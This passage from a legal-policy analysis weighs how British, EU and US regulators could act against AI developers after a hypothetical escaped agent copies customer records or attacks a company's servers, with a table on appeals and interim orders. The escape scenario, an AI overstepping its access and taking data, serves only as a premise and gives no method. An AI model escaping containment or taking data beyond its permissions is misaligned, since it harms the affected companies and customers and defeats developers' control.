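The Federal Trade Commission can investigate without a new law. In October, it reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents. If it tried to punish misleading claims about safety, the Supreme Court's limits on refunds and in-house penalties would still apply, and the president could stop the case.

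### What British regulators can use now

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. The government's AI Security Institute tests models, mostly by agreement with developers, but cannot fine developers or order changes. Other agencies have to use laws they already enforce.

If an escaped agent copied customer records from a British company, the Information Commissioner could investigate the developer for using personal data unlawfully and the hacked company for poor security. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An investigation like this is probably the strongest British option after an escape. If the agent took only source code that contained no personal data, the Commissioner would have little basis for a case.

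The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could fine a developer that misled consumers about a product's safety. It could also act over training data or control of a market, but not over an escape that had no effect on competition or consumers. Ofcom's online safety powers apply to some chatbots, particularly those that search the web or let users share content, but do not obviously cover an agent that attacks a company's servers. A police force could investigate the hacking as a crime, but it would have to prove that a person intended the unauthorised access.

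A British regulator can bring a fairly ordinary case about data or misleading claims, but it would struggle to challenge poor testing directly. The ordinary case is more likely to survive an appeal because it is less novel, but developers would learn less from the ruling about how they must control their models.

### Orders that bind during an appeal

| Decision | Who decides first | Standard of review | Legal costs | Effect during an appeal |
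|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act fine | Commission | Legality, plus the court's own view of the amount | Loser pays, usually a small part of a large claim | Company pays provisionally or gives a guarantee |
| AI Act restriction on a model | Commission | Legality only | Same | Binds unless a court suspends it |
| CMA competition decision | CMA | Merits | Loser pays, often with large deductions | Orders bind unless the tribunal suspends them; fines wait |
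| Information Commissioner's decision | Commissioner | Merits | Each side normally pays its own | Orders usually wait, except in urgent cases; fines wait |
| California's case against OpenAI | Judge | Law afresh, with deference on facts | Each side pays its own lawyers | A ban on conduct normally binds; an order to do something new usually waits |
| US federal order with no special rule | Agency | Law afresh, with deference on technical judgments | Each side pays its own lawyers | Usually binds unless a court postpones it |

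The last column can matter more than the others because developers replace their models quickly. Suppose a developer plans to sell a model for 12 months, and a regulator restricts it after three. Each month of restriction prevents €2 million of harm, and the appeal takes two years. If the order takes effect immediately, it prevents €18 million of harm over the remaining nine months. If it is suspended until the appeal ends, it prevents none of that harm even if the regulator wins, because the model will already have left the market.

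The developer faces the opposite risk, that a restriction takes effect immediately and is later annulled. If it would have earned €50 million a month, nine months of restriction would cost it €450 million, and winning later would not restore the sales. To get compensation, it would have to show that the Commission committed a "sufficiently serious" breach of EU law and that the breach caused its loss. In 2022, the General Court rejected a claim by the delivery company UPS for about €1.7 billion, although the EU courts had annulled the Commission's decision to block its purchase of a rival. The Commission has to pay interest when a fine is annulled, but it may owe nothing for a wrongful restriction that cost the company more.

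Both sides would therefore work hard on the first weeks of the case. To suspend an EU order, a company must show that it has a serious legal argument, that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm, and that its interests outweigh the public's. EU judges do not usually treat lost money as irreparable. In 2004, the president of what is now the General Court refused to suspend the orders against Microsoft, although the final judgment took almost three more years. An AI developer could argue that its users would move permanently to a competitor, which would be harder to dismiss than a temporary loss of income.

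In California, the same dispute may be over whether an order forbids conduct or requires action. A ban on running test agents with internet access only forbids conduct, so it would normally remain in force while OpenAI appealed. An order to build a new containment system requires action, so it would usually be suspended during the appeal. The attorney general therefore has a reason to ask for bans, and OpenAI has a reason to argue that a ban would in effect require it to rebuild its testing programme.

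Italy's temporary ban led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within weeks, while Italy's fine never took effect. A regulator worried about an immediate danger should therefore care most about whether its order will apply during an appeal. But an order that applies right away gives the company a stronger reason to challenge it, and the regulator has to justify the order when it knows the least about what happened.

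A binding order may also be too narrow. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could say it had shut down the model in question and moved to another. The Commission's strongest power under Article 93 concerns models on the market, so it may not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

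Pandit suggested restricting a model's internet access until the developer had dealt with the model's safety problems. A regulator could apply this restriction to every model the developer tests, so that it would still matter after the first model was replaced. In the EU, however, the Commission would probably need an evaluation before requesting the restriction, and would have to defend it against the argument that the AI Act does not cover testing.
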